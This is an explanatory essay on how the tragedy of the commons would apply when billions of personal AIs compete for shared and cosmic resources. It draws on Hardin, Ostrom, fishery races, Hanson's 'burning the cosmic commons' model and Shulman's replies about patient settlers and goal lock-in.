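# The tragedy of the commons when each person's AI competes for shared and cosmic resources

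## Shared resources and AIs that each serve one person

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource that occurs because each user gains from taking more while the harm falls on everyone. Economists and ecologists developed the idea for pastures, fisheries and oil fields, but it also applies to a future in which every person has a capable AI system working for them. Billions of these systems would draw on one atmosphere and one set of orbits. If they can also send out probes, automated spacecraft that build industry and copies of themselves where they land, they would draw on one solar system and a finite number of reachable galaxies. Even if each AI did exactly what its user wanted, together they might ruin what they share or use up much of its value competing for it. People who have thought about this disagree on how likely it is and what sort of agreement would prevent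 it.

A commons is a resource that is hard to keep people from using, and what one person takes from it is no longer there for others. Fish in the open sea are an example. A sandwich is not a commons, because its owner can simply refuse to share it, and neither is a weather forecast, because a million people can listen without using it up. Both properties are matters of degree, and technology can change them, as barbed wire did by making grazing land easier to close off. A commons can also have an owner, since a fishery may belong to a state, a village, a company or nobody. Writers on the subject call the matter and energy beyond Earth, which nobody yet owns or controls, the cosmic commons.

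### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the tragedy of the commons in a 1968 essay that was mainly about population growth. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, point out that economists had studied the problem before Hardin, who did not cite them. Hardin contributed the image of a pasture open to all, where a herder decides whether to add one more animal. The herder keeps all the proceeds from that animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, so the herder adds it, and so does everyone else.

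Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each animal earns its owner, after the cost of raising it, $220 minus $1 for every animal on the pasture, because crowding makes them all thinner. The herders as a group earn the most with 110 animals, eleven each, when every animal earns $110 and the total is $12,100. If one herder adds a twelfth, it earns $109 but reduces the earnings of that herder's other eleven by $1 each, for a net gain of $98. The other nine herders, who have 99 animals among them, lose $99, so the group ends up $1 poorer. All ten herders have the same incentive, and adding animals stops being profitable only when each has twenty. The 200 animals then earn $20 each, or $4,000 in total, about a third of the maximum, even though every herder has calculated correctly.

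The loss grows with the number of users. If n herders share a pasture and each acts alone, together they earn 4n/(n + 1)² of the best possible income. That is 89% for two herders, 33% for ten, 4% for a hundred and almost nothing for billions. The exact figures depend on the straight-line fall in value and on the assumption that the herders never talk to one another, which matters a great deal.

### Sinks, crowded spaces and unclaimed prizes

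People use the word "commons" for several problems that need different remedies. The atmosphere is a sink that fills up as it takes in carbon dioxide. A power company that emits a tonne harms everyone a little, but it gains nothing from emitting that tonne before a rival does. Earth orbit gets crowded, and each satellite raises the risk of collision for the rest. The harm again depends on the number of satellites, regardless of who launched first. An unowned asteroid or star becomes a prize if the first to arrive may keep it. Later arrivals get nothing, so competitors have a reason to spend resources just to get there first.

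*The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) draws a related distinction in property law, between rules that give the first taker the whole stock of a resource and rules that give the taker only a single flow from it. A homesteader who reaches a plot owns the land, while a fisher who lands a cod owns only that cod. Economists had shown that first possession can waste value through racing or overexploitation, and Lueck found that the form of waste depends on whether the taker gets the stock or the flow. A star would be a very large stock, and a claim to it would last for billions of years.

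Economists call this waste rent dissipation. Rent is the surplus a resource yields above the cost of working it, and it is dissipated when people lose that surplus in the effort of competing for it. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation at sea to the fact that open fisheries yield no rent. Hardin's pasture would lose its rent in the same way if newcomers could join the ten herders. They would bring animals as long as one more earned anything at all, and the herd would grow towards 220, where the pasture is full and nobody profits from it.

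A race to claim an unowned resource can use up the whole gain from it, even if the resource itself is undamaged. In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), the economist David Haddock gave an example adapted from Yoram Barzel's research on the timing of inventions. A farmer's labour and tools earn 200 a year in the settled East. On an empty plot in the West, their potential earnings rise by ten a year, reaching 200 in year t. The best time to move is year t. But if the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, somebody will move a year early, giving up ten to secure the later surplus, and somebody else will then move two years early. At a discount rate of 10%, the process ends with a farmer occupying the land in year t − 10 and earning 100 there instead of 200 in the East. Valued at year t, the earnings given up over those ten years come to 1,100, which equals the value of the future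 surplus, so opening up the land produces no net gain.

Haddock mentioned the Moon in the same article. Nobody owned its surface, and anyone could see that it might one day be worth mining. Haddock judged first possession a particularly wasteful way to assign ownership of resources that people can identify well before they are worth using.

Total loss is the extreme case. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* notes that early models reached it by assuming identical users, and that later theory and observation found that some rents survive. A farmer whose wagon is much faster than anyone else's only has to leave slightly before the next-fastest farmer would, so he keeps the value of his advantage. People who all rely on a few similar AI models would be more alike as competitors than people have ever been, which could bring losses closer to total, though they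 would still differ in wealth and in where they start.

A race of this kind started and later stopped in Alaska's halibut fishery. Managers had set science-based catch limits since the early twentieth century to prevent overfishing, but they had not divided the limit among the boats. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) recounts that the season lasted about 125 days in 1975. More and stronger boats joined, and by 1980 managers had cut it to about 25 days to keep the fleet from exceeding the limit. By the late 1980s, thousands of vessels were racing to fish in an opening of two or three days. Crews went out in bad weather and abandoned gear that went on killing fish. *Slowing the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith) describes the same pattern in fisheries worldwide, with competitors overinvesting in vessels.

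In 1995 the managers gave each quota holder a fixed share of the catch. Seasons have since averaged 145 days, deaths at sea fell, and the yearly loss of halibut to abandoned gear dropped from 1.8 million pounds to 180,000. However, the first holders received their shares free while later entrants had to buy them, and some small ports lost their landings. The reform also did not secure the fish stock, which Kotlarov put near a historic low in 2017. The sequence still matters for anyone designing rules for space, because limiting the total catch without agreeing on who got what had turned overuse into a race for fish.

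### Hardin's two remedies and what Ostrom found

Hardin saw two ways out of the tragedy. A government could regulate use of the resource or divide it into private property. Frischmann and colleagues object that Hardin ruled out other solutions by assuming that the herders in his pasture story cannot talk to each other or make rules. They also argue that he confused a commons with open access, where anyone may take anything.

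Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, won a share of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on communities that had found other ways. Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and the like. Among 44 groups of inshore fishers that they examined in detail, 33 had worked out informal rules of their own about who could fish where and how. In Nepal, researchers compared irrigation systems that farmers ran with systems that the government ran, and the farmers' systems grew more rice, got more water to the fields at the far end and stayed in better repair. Ostrom first looked for particular rules that went with success and could not find any, since they varied too much from place to place. What the long-lived systems had in common was more general:

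- clear boundaries, around the resource and around the group entitled to use it;
- rules that suit local conditions and share out the costs in proportion to the benefits;
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect;
- monitoring of both the harvest and the resource, by users or by people who answer to them;
- graduated sanctions, light for a first offence and heavier for repeated ones;
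- quick and cheap ways of settling disputes;
- a government that recognises the users' right to make their own rules;
- where the resource is part of something larger, several layers of organisation, one nested in another.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested the list. In about two-thirds of them, the robust systems met most of the conditions and the failed ones did not.

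Laboratory experiments help separate the causes. Ostrom and colleagues gave eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less as it filled. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the pool. Theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and the players put in even more. When they were allowed to talk face to face, earnings rose sharply, even though nothing enforced their promises. Groups whose members could fine one another but not talk lost their gains to the fines. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible return. In a field version in Colombia, five villages could talk, while five others faced an official limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. The villages under the official limit took more from the forest than the villages that could talk.

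Hardin came some way towards this position. After three decades of criticism, *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998) called the omission of the word "unmanaged" the most serious mistake of the original essay. It held that a managed commons may work or fail, and only an unmanaged one is sure to end in ruin. Hardin and Ostrom therefore disagree much less than their reputations suggest. This leaves open the question of which commons people can manage. Ostrom's evidence on this is limited because it comes mostly from villages, irrigation channels and inshore waters, where users know one another and there is a state in the background. The first condition on Ostrom's list is a clear boundary around the group of users. For the atmosphere, that group is the whole human population, and for the stars it has no boundary at all.

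### Why alignment does not settle it

Much work on AI safety concerns a different danger, that an AI might pursue ends nobody gave it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano described the goal of intent alignment as an AI that is trying to do what we want it to do. The opposite would be a system whose aims conflict with people's, such as one trying to fill the universe with paperclips. The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, so an intent-aligned system may still make a bad mistake because it misreads an instruction or lacks a fact.

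Christiano's "we" includes many people who want different things. An AI acts for a principal, the person or group whose wishes it follows. Suppose the engineering succeeds completely and every person on Earth has an AI that is faithful to that person alone. One of these AIs works for a herder with eleven animals. It calculates that a twelfth would bring in $98 and recommends buying it. An AI that kept quiet for the neighbours' sake would be serving somebody other than its principal. Better AI makes the herder's calculation quicker and more accurate, but overgrazing isn't caused by miscalculation.

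One reply is that people want more than money, and that an AI could help them work out what else they want. A principal's reflected goals are what that person would want after thinking it through at length with an AI's help. Someone who starts out wanting a bigger house may end up wanting a quieter life, or the survival of some species. If reflection makes people care more about one another, it shrinks the tragedy by more than one might expect. If each of the ten herders values a neighbour's dollar at ten cents of their own, they settle at between 18 and 19 animals each, and the pasture earns a little over half of its maximum, up from a third. At fifty cents, it earns more than nine-tenths.

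This works because the herders agree about what a dollar is worth. People who have reflected on their goals may still share no such measure of value. One person may conclude, after years of honest thought, that distant galaxies should hold as many happy lives as possible, another that they should stay untouched, and a third that they belong to a particular god. None of them is selfish, but each has reason to get there before the others. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would converge on if they knew more and had grown up further together. Where such convergence exists, AIs serving different people would have little to fight over, but an AI that serves one person has no duty to look for it.

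### What capable AI changes

For most of history the cosmic commons needed no rules because nobody could reach it, and even the atmosphere was partly protected because few people could afford to burn much fuel. Capable AI removes such limits. It offers skilled labour, including the design of factories and rockets, to anyone who can pay for the computing, and if machines can build more machines, industry can grow far faster than it has with human workers. AI also speeds up decisions. The halibut managers had years to watch their season collapse and argue about a remedy, but a contest among AIs might be over before a legislature had scheduled a hearing.

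Making the race cheaper doesn't make it less wasteful either. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* tests this on more than 73,000 homestead claims from rushes in which settlers raced for plots. People raced faster where racing cost less or the land was better. This suggests that if spaceflight became cheaper, competitors would spend part of the savings on going faster, though how much speed is worth buying depends on how strongly extra spending raises a competitor's share of the prize.

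The same abilities make agreement easier. Several of Ostrom's conditions mainly require human time, because people have to monitor fishing, hear complaints about stolen water and attend meetings. AIs could do this work around the clock, count every launch and every tonne of emissions, and bargain for millions of people who would never meet. Most of the improvement in the laboratory came from letting people talk, which AIs can do as much as needed. It is less certain that AIs would keep their promises, since scolding may have no effect on them. The subjects in those experiments talked face to face, and when the total came out higher than agreed, they scolded the cheaters without knowing who they were.

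Timing may determine how much these savings matter. In Alaska, several public bodies could together set the total catch, divide it among fishers and punish cheats, and inspectors could meet the boats when they returned to port. Probes sent to other stars would not return to be inspected. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled what the probes' owners would do without any prior agreement, and he expects them to use up much of what they reach in the race to reach more.

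## The view that uncoordinated expansion burns the resources it claims

If intelligent life is fairly common and some of it spreads from star to star, somebody should have reached Earth by now, yet astronomers see no sign of anyone. This puzzle led Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, to ask what a wave of settlers would leave behind in the regions it had crossed. Earlier writers had mostly relied on hunches about what advanced societies are like. Some thought that life fills every niche it can, while the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive societies would destroy themselves before they got far. Hanson instead asked which settlers would still be at the front after a very long time, regardless of what most settlers would want.

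Hanson's answer rests on four conditions. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so the first probe to land there gets it. Settlers differ in what they want, or their wants change from one generation to the next. Each colony decides for itself what to launch and when. The process runs for many generations before the wave meets another from elsewhere. Hanson thought the speed of light made the lack of ownership plausible, since it is hard to see who could police a claim ahead of probes already travelling at a good fraction of that speed. To keep the mathematics manageable, he also assumed that technology has stopped improving and is the same in every colony, and that a probe which finds its target occupied is too weak to try another.

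### One survivor per launch

A probe that lands in a system starts a colony, which after some time has resources R, over and above the fixed cost of its launching equipment. New probes cost C each, so it can launch N = R/C of them. Most die on the way, through internal faults or collisions with dust grains and cosmic rays. Hanson writes A for the number of probes a colony has to launch for one to survive on average, and A rises with the distance x that they fly. At the very front, where all the systems ahead are empty, the average number of new colonies that one colony founds is

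G = N/A = R/(C·A).

The time between landings, T, is the years a colony spends growing plus the years its probes spend in flight. A line of settlers moves outwards at an average speed of x/T. Settlers can raise this speed by flying farther between stops, launching sooner or building faster probes, but each lowers G. More probes fail on a longer flight, a colony that launches early has fewer probes to send, and faster probes take more resources to build.

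As long as G is above one, a colony can trade some of its surplus offspring for speed and still expect at least one successor. Settlers who make this trade reach the empty systems first, but those who push G below one die out. After enough generations, the only strategy left at the front is the one with the highest speed, x/T, that keeps G at one or more. G is exactly one at that maximum, because a colony with any surplus could trade it for more speed.

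Suppose a colony needs 400 years to grow large enough to launch a million probes, and that its growth then slows down. The probes fly at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives each ten light-years of flight. If the colony aims at stars 40 light-years away, one probe in 10,000 arrives, which is enough to found a hundred new colonies. Growth and flight together take 480 years, so the frontier advances at 8.3% of the speed of light. If the colony aims at stars 60 light-years away, it loses all but one of its million probes. But the frontier then advances 60 light-years every 520 years, or 11.5% of the speed of light, and after 5,000 years it is about 160 light-years farther out than it would be with the shorter flights.

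A little bad luck would end a line with a single survivor in each generation, but slightly shorter hops let the line grow with almost no loss of speed. With hops of 59 light-years, 1.26 probes survive on average, enough for the line to grow ten-thousandfold in 40 generations. Settlers who stop every 40 light-years, and whose line multiplies by a hundred each generation, then increasingly find the systems ahead of them already occupied.

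If the colony launched early, sending 10,000 probes 40 light-years after 300 years, its line would advance at only 10.5% of the speed of light. It would do better to wait until it has a million probes and send them farther. Hanson proved more generally that when the risk per light-year is constant, colonies at the front do not launch until their local growth has begun to slow.

### Where the waste lies

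In this model, colonies waste growth on probes that die. In the example, a colony turns all the easily used material of a star system into a million probes, and 999,999 of them are destroyed. Settlers who fly 40 light-years at a time use 10,000 probes for each new colony, so the race uses a hundred times as many. The number of stars stays the same, so the extra 990,000 probes only get settlers there earlier, which is also all that Haddock's homesteaders gained by moving west too soon. When G is one, each system's harvest is just enough to establish one replacement farther out, with nothing left for any other purpose.

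Better engineering would change the form of this waste without reducing it. Hanson calculated how much settlers at the front would put into making probes tougher. If the risk per light-year is constant, making probes twice as hard to destroy reduces the number a colony needs to launch to its square root. A thousand tough probes could then replace a million ordinary ones, and the colony would spend up to a thousand times as many resources on each. By the same rule, it would replace a trillion ordinary probes with a million tougher ones. There would be fewer wrecks, but since G = 1 means that C·A = R, delivering one probe would still use everything the system could quickly supply. In the extreme case, each system might launch one enormous armoured ship.

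Selection at the front also determines what the settlers there care about. Hanson found that in a steadily moving wave, they would wait any length of time for an investment to pay off, as long as the return kept up with the wave. They discount only what falls behind the wave, which includes most of what a settled society might want to do at home.

None of them needs to have chosen this outcome. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and his co-authors, restates the argument, noting that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to expand into empty territory whenever they could. This explanation depends little on individual motives, because the groups that stayed at home are not the ones that filled the new territory. The paper allows that perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations would ever expand in this way, and argues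 that those few would dominate what can be seen in the universe. That is a reasonable basis for predicting what astronomers will find, but it does not show that a race among the descendants of humans is likely.

### What the fire leaves behind

The model in the 1998 paper predicts that the wave leaves a great deal behind, although the title suggests that it consumes everything. Settlers at the front want material that supports rapid growth and have no use for the rest. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to give them an acceptable return. Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash and hardly touches the thick trunks. He thought this might explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light.

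The wave of settlement would miss some systems. Behind the front, as settlements become common, probes have trouble telling which systems are still free, and more of them arrive at occupied ones. Past some point, a flight no longer gains enough resources to replace those it uses, so the settled fraction stays below 100%. A planet like Earth could therefore sit undisturbed in a region that settlers had crossed long ago. When Hanson announced the paper in March 1998, he wrote that the model also predicts many used-up systems and crashed probes, which gives astronomers one way to test it.

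The size of the loss depends on how much of each system the settlers can use quickly. The Sun holds more than 99% of the solar system's mass, so if the settlers use only asteroids and small planets before moving on, they burn a very small part of the matter they pass. If they find a fast way to turn a star into energy, they might burn nearly all of it. Hanson's equations work in either case, because R stands for whatever a colony can use quickly, but they don't specify what share of the system's total resources R represents.

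In the 1998 model, the resources left unburned are also of little use to anyone, because colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up instead of building where they are. Hanson called the neglect of slower waves perhaps the paper's most serious gap. Settlers with other preferences might follow and live on what the racers had ignored. If they set out from the same place at less than 79% of the racers' speed, they would at any moment have reached less than half of the racers' volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

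Ten years after the first paper, Hanson's book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, about life a million years from now, described those who stay in more detail. A line of settlers can remain competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves some capital behind. The colonists who remain with that capital may give up on the race, develop their own system, and then send probes to abandoned systems nearby. A few such colonists would be enough to make the whole region busy and full. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed system takes far more resources than it yields, so they would also keep what they had.

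This changes the kind of loss more than it removes it. The racers have still burned the fast resources. The slow ones go to whoever the racers left behind, and Hanson expects their character to be fairly arbitrary, since the race selects only weakly against leaving someone behind and hardly affects what sort of person stays. A galaxy could be full of life and still contain almost nothing that most people on Earth would have chosen after reflection.

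### When coordination would count

In the 2008 chapter, the outcome depends on how strongly people coordinate during a "crucial era", which begins when competitive travel between the stars first becomes possible. Early in this period, the home system's economy and technology are still improving quickly, so it can send later, richer and better-equipped ships to overtake anyone who leaves against the rules. Once technology levels off, the pursuers have no better engines than the fugitives and can't exceed the speed of light, so they never catch up. Weapons don't help much, because a more distant target has more time to move before a shot arrives. After enough varied settlers have gone far enough, threats and rewards from the centre have little influence on the frontier.

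According to the 1998 result about launch dates, settlers bent on winning would do best to wait until growth at home had started to slow, which is roughly when the home system could no longer catch them. The incentive to race would therefore arrive at about the same time as the loss of control, and an agreement would have to be working by then. That date might not be far off, because Hanson thought the economy might begin to double every two weeks within this century. If energy use kept pace, an economy that started from today's consumption would need the Sun's entire output in less than two years, so growth at that rate could not last long.

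Hanson's example of complete coordination is a strong, stable central government that keeps all settlers to nearly the same personality for a million years, with each settler working to prevent deviation among neighbours, descendants and their own future selves. If these settlers all wanted slow expansion, expansion would be slow. The race to expand might also produce limited cooperation. Related colonies could form what Hanson calls threads, which exclude outsiders and ensure that no two of their probes head for the same star. A thread wastes less on conflicts among its members, but it uses the resources it saves to compete with other threads.

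He presented all of this tentatively. He thought there was at least a 5% chance that his whole set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of human descendants in a million years, and said he meant neither to praise that future nor to warn against it.

In a later essay, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson considered what a strong world government would do about the problem. He expects governments to keep growing in scale and to manage economic competition, population growth and drifting values. Independent colonies could undo all of that, so the authorities might ban settlement beyond some distance they could control. A ban would save the cosmic commons from burning, but it would also keep everyone from using it. It would also have to stop every attempt to leave, because one group that escaped and kept expanding would cancel all the earlier successes.

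*Against the Empire* (2008), a critique of the idea that civilisations naturally expand, treats Hanson's scenario as almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansion and concludes that people who can see the danger this early should avoid it. In Hanson's model, seeing the danger isn't enough, because those who take the warning seriously stay at home or travel slowly, and those who ignore it take the frontier. Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests that, after enough generations of competition, just one or two initial colonists determined to win at any cost could be enough to produce this outcome. A general belief that racing is foolish would therefore change little unless it led to rules that bound the people who disagreed.

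### Long flights and refuelling on the way

Everything so far depends on there being many generations, but there might be only two or three. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a project that sends probes from a single solar system straight to every galaxy within reach. Each probe that arrives builds an industry and sends other probes to the stars around it. Hanson's chapter assumes that no probe can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg reply, in effect, that an inert machine that can survive a long flight between stars can probably survive one between galaxies.

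Collisions with dust are the main danger on such a flight. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that, for unshielded probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light, about 31 launches would be needed for one to arrive at the farthest reachable galaxies, some 13 billion light-years away, and they round this up to 40. In Hanson's notation, A is then 40 for a journey across the reachable universe, compared with a million for a journey of 60 light-years in the worked example.

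They use this design to argue against Hanson. His model resembles human exploration, with short hops and a stop at each new place for supplies, so it contains a long series of colonies in which values can drift towards racing. If every colony is at most two or three steps from the original culture, values have little time to drift, and they see no tendency to waste resources. The founders could also control the whole project more easily.

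Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the low losses are sensitive to the amount of dust. The number of launches needed per arrival rises exponentially with dust density. With ten times as many dangerous particles, that number would rise from 31 to 31^10, or several hundred trillion. Flights to distant galaxies would then be infeasible without shielding, and expansion would return to shorter hops and more generations.

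Even if long flights are possible, probes could still go through many generations. A probe in the Armstrong and Sandberg design is switched off for nearly the whole voyage. A competitor might build one that collects gas, dust and perhaps stars on the way and uses them to copy itself without stopping. It would arrive as a swarm wide enough to settle a whole galaxy at once. If an inert probe had a head start of 10,000 years at the same speed, its offspring could spread at most 10,000 light-years from where it landed before the swarm arrived. In a disc-shaped galaxy 100,000 light-years across, this is about 4% of the area, and the swarm would take most of the rest.

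Refuelling in flight could be very destructive. The matter along the route is nearly at rest, so a probe moving close to the speed of light has to accelerate it to its own speed before adding it to the fleet. Momentum is conserved, so other matter or radiation has to go backwards. To keep its speed at 99% of the speed of light, a fleet needs at least 14 kilograms of stationary matter for every kilogram it takes along, even with perfect engines. At 99.9% it needs nearly 45. Whatever it throws back is moving the wrong way for anyone who follows, and is harder for them to use. The first fleet through a region would gain a large advantage by ruining the next one's supplies, and much of the matter in the reachable universe might end up as exhaust.

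Such a fleet might not be faster than one that flies straight without refuelling. It would have to either accelerate its supplies to its own speed or stop, load them and start again, and both take a great deal of energy. Extra speed also gains little near the speed of light. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light covers only 0.9% more distance in a given time than one at 99%, so a detour of 1% to reach a star would cancel the benefit.

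The best reply is that stops could be rare. A fleet that paused only occasionally could still average more than 90% of the speed of light. Probes on similar routes would still compete to make the fewest stops, but a fleet that seldom refuels leaves most matter alone, which weakens the case that the race would consume most of what it passed. Nobody has worked out how much material such a fleet could gather, or whether later settlers could recover energy from its exhaust. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a 2026 paper from the research group Forethought that revisits Hanson's scenario, calls the likely size of the waste unclear.

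Copying in flight matters to Hanson's argument even if the amount burned is modest. A fleet carrying a society of AIs or simulated people could go through any number of generations between two galaxies, and could redesign its engines and its goals on the way. But if the highest practical speed were well below that of light, settlers could exchange messages as they spread, which would make agreement easier.

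### Which assumptions billions of AIs would meet

AIs that each serve one person would supply the variety that Hanson's model requires from the beginning. If one person in a million wanted above all to hold the most distant claim possible, about 8,000 people would each have an AI competently pursuing that wish. Many of them might drop it on reflection, but the model's result would change only if almost none of them kept it.

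*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an online essay that generalises Hanson's argument, points out that settlers with many different values could claim territory first and pursue those values later. The essay treats this as a reason to expect weaker selection among values, and cites Carl Shulman's argument that settlers who want to create happy lives would expand nearly as well as settlers who care only about expanding. But weaker selection doesn't necessarily mean less waste. If everyone races equally hard, kind values may stay as common as they were at the start while the racers burn just as much fuel.

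The assumption that values change fits AI less well. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI gives several reasons why advanced AI systems might keep their goals indefinitely. They could use error correction when they copy themselves, they would not age and be replaced by successors who disagreed, and someone could restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. An AI that travelled to another galaxy and faithfully kept the goals its principal held after reflection would not become a racer just because racers were doing well. Selection could still favor some of the goals that existed at launch over others, but no new goals would arise.

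*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that if a civilisation fixes its values early enough, selection within it ends and only selection between civilisations remains. Early enough here means before those racing to expand have outcompeted the rest. But if billions of AIs were each fixed on a different person's goals, selection within the civilisation would still have plenty of variety to act on.

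The colonies would be autonomous in the sense that matters to Hanson. A probe at even the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth. It would remain loyal to its principal, but anyone else would have little control over it. That loyalty could be useful if the principal had made a promise before launch, because the probe could be sent to keep that promise even a million years later. Hanson's colonists could not be relied on to do the same, because their preferences change.

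The lack of ownership would remain. Assadi writes that a world government, strong agreement among many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, keep competition from deciding the future. The last of these seems the weakest for empty space, because Hanson assumes in his chapter that defence takes few resources, and the race happens anyway. Settlers who can hold a system permanently have less to fear from their neighbours once they arrive, but they have more to gain by arriving first.

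The number of generations is the most doubtful condition. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right about long flights, selection would have only two or three rounds, too few for the racers' advantage to build up. Billions of capable AIs might race even without that selection. Hanson's settlers end up with the fastest strategy because all the others have fallen behind, whereas an AI could work out that strategy before its first launch. The AI would adopt it only if its principal gained more from arriving early than it lost by travelling faster.

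## The view that expansion is cheap and patient settlers keep pace

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued in 2012 that settlers who care about more than speed can still travel at nearly full speed and pursue their other goals later. If he is right, the race that Hanson modelled need not favour settlers who care only about speed, and it may leave most of the universe's resources intact.

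### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time, with no one else in reach. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and any welfare they produce is slight or negative. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, there would be little point in trying to save the rest. But if the two split the resources evenly and wasted none, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians took everything.

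A probe already has to carry an AI, star charts and a large library of technology. Shulman guessed that this might take many exabytes of memory (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and that an instruction to start producing welfare once the expansion is over might add a billionth to that. Memory is a small part of the probe's mass compared with its engines, fuel and tools, so the extra instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind. The instruction could simply be to obey orders sent later from home.

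A ship travelling close to the speed of light covers 0.01 light years in less than four days. If the first to land owns the star, a settler who always arrives four days late gets nothing. But arrival times on voyages of that length would vary, because the gaps between stars differ and some probes hit meteorites. If this spread the arrivals over a thousand years, a four-day lag would change the winner in roughly one race in 100,000.

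Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would at first burn resources for speed as the Locusts do, since each extra system they reach is worth more to them than the fuel. His argument that the waste would not be large therefore depends on how long the race lasts and when extra speed is no longer worth the fuel.

### The limit that cosmic expansion sets

The space between distant galaxies is growing, and some are receding so fast that nothing leaving here now could ever reach them. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe, and says most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond it. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it.

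If the two civilisations started 10 light years apart, they would have to travel 10 trillion light years before the Eudaimonians lagged by even that much. That is about 600 times the distance to Ord's limit, so Shulman could be wrong about the handicap by a factor of several hundred without much damage to his argument. In a race without end, any handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians, who would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years.

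The limit is less certain than it was in 2012. Ord's figures assume that expansion keeps accelerating, as it does in the standard cosmological model, where dark energy drives the acceleration and has a constant density. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper named after that model, describes results from DESI, a survey that has measured the distances of more than 20 million galaxies. Combined with other data, the results give evidence for varying dark energy at three to four standard deviations. In an extreme version of the fit, the acceleration has already stopped, though the paper describes such behaviour as surprising and notes shortcomings in the formula that produces it. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* that dark energy is decaying. In one model they examined, the favoured future may end with the universe collapsing.

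A collapse would still end the race. Shulman's argument would be weaker if the acceleration faded and the universe kept expanding gently, because settlers could then reach new galaxies forever. Even then, a handicap of one part in a trillion would take trillions of years to matter.

### Goals that do not mutate

Living things make errors when they reproduce, and over enough generations the errors that help a lineage expand will spread. Shulman, like Assadi, expected error correction to prevent this in AIs. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman later co-wrote, explains how well it works. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a bit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of eleven about four times in 10 billion. An AI can also protect its calculations by running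 each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result.

Error correction protects the wording of a goal better than its meaning. An AI at work in the world has to learn, and *AGI and Lock-in* warns that learning can shift its goals even when the hardware works without error. Suppose a probe has orders to create happy people, and centuries of contact with new kinds of mind change what it counts as a person. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests restoring earlier versions and having copies that have learned less check those that have learned more. The checking has to happen where the probe is, because home is too far away. A probe that is switched off in flight learns nothing during that time, so most of the risk comes at its stops.

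### Why burning pays less towards the end

Shulman suggested that in an all-out race, settlers might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations would help the leading probes go a trillionth faster. Such projects make sense only while there is much empty territory ahead. As it fills up, each gain in speed wins fewer new colonies, and the last settlers to claim a system have no reason to burn its resources.

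Geometry helps here, because about half of the reachable galaxies lie in the outermost fifth of the range. The number of colonies each colony founds matters even more. Suppose every colony burns its resources to launch the next generation, except those in the last generation, which have nowhere to go. If each colony founds a hundred others, 99% of all colonies are in the last generation and stay intact. If each founds only one, then after forty generations only one colony in forty is intact. In Hanson's model, the fastest strategy is to found a single successor, so competition over many short hops pushes settlers towards the worst case.

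Shulman also treated the Eudaimonians as one group with one aim, which could slow down once it had beaten its rivals. But billions of kind principals who disagreed about how to use galaxies might keep racing until nothing was left to claim.

### Self-control, mutants and the cost of defence

In the comments below Shulman's argument, Hanson agreed that a group controlling a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of whatever remained unburned. But he wrote that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, because the group would have to compete as hard as everyone else at first and start using a system only when it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This seems right for AIs that faithfully serve their principals, and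 it removes the most natural objection from Hanson's argument about human settlers, that they would lack the self-control. The group would still need to control a large part of the early frontier, since patience only helps it keep a share it already has.

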